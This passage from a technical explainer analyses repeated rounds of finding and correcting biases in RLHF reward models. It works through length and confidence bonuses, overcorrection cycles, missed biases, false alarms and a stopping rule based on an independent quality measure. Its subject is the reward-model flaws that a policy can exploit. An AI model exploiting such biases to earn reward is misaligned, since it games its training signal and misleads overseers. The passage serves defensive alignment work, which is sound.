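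$$V_{\text{after}} = V_{\text{before}} - \omega(2-\omega)\,m^2$$

Every correction with $\omega$ between 0 and 2 reduces the total bias, even when some biases are still unlisted. An individual coefficient may grow, but the process can't return to an earlier state. Under these conditions, the process can cycle only if a correction is at least twice as large as it should be.

With bonuses of 1 for length and 0.5 for confidence and a correlation of 0.6, corrections of exactly twice the right size give this sequence:

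| Step | Length coefficient | Confidence coefficient | Total bias $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.5 | 1.85 |
| Correct length | −1.6 | 0.5 | 1.85 |
| Correct confidence | −1.6 | 1.42 | 1.85 |
| Correct length again | −0.10 | 1.42 | 1.85 |
| Correct confidence again | −0.10 | −1.30 | 1.85 |

Each round finds a real bias and reverses its slope, but the total never falls. Fine-tuning on pairs in which one feature always loses could overshoot like this.

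Smaller corrections can also fail to converge if the answers change between rounds. Correcting length once in this example leaves $q - 0.3L + 0.5C$, with a total bias of 0.16. If the retrained policy then writes answers in which length and confidence have a correlation of −0.6, the total bias rises to 0.52, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

A removed bias can also return when the feature involved partly reflects real quality. If a full length correction also removes credit that thorough answers deserve, a later search may find that the reward model undervalues thoroughness, and fixing that may restore some of the length bonus. Something like this overcorrection has already happened with the newer reward models that penalise correct but wordy answers. A new search would list that penalty as a new bias.

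The developer has to keep every bias found so far on the list, and measure the size and direction of each one's effect after every repair, to notice when the repairs are going in a circle. These measurements need a fixed set of answers, so that rounds can be compared, and new answers from the current policy. The main experiments in *RewardExplainer* cover only one round of discovery and retraining, so they don't show whether repeated rounds settle.

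Finding no new biases isn't enough reason to stop searching, because the search may have missed some. If a bias affects 2% of answer pairs, a random sample of 50 pairs has a 36% chance of containing none of them. UNMASK found no significant pattern among 95 candidates in the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava say they cannot tell whether there was nothing to find or whether their code couldn't express it. A developer can estimate how much a search misses by training known biases into a copy of the reward model and counting how many the search finds.

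More rounds also raise the chance of flagging a harmless feature as a bias. Testing 95 harmless features at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms on average, and each could lead to an unnecessary repair. UNMASK guards against this within one search, but a developer who reuses the same held-out answers in every round gradually loses that protection.

A stopping rule therefore needs a measure of quality that is not used in the search or the retraining, such as maths problems with known answers or careful human ratings of the policy's outputs. The developer could stop when several repairs in a row fail to improve that measure by more than its margin of error, and undo any repair that lowers it. Some small biases would remain, and the developer would have to test for them again whenever the policy changed.
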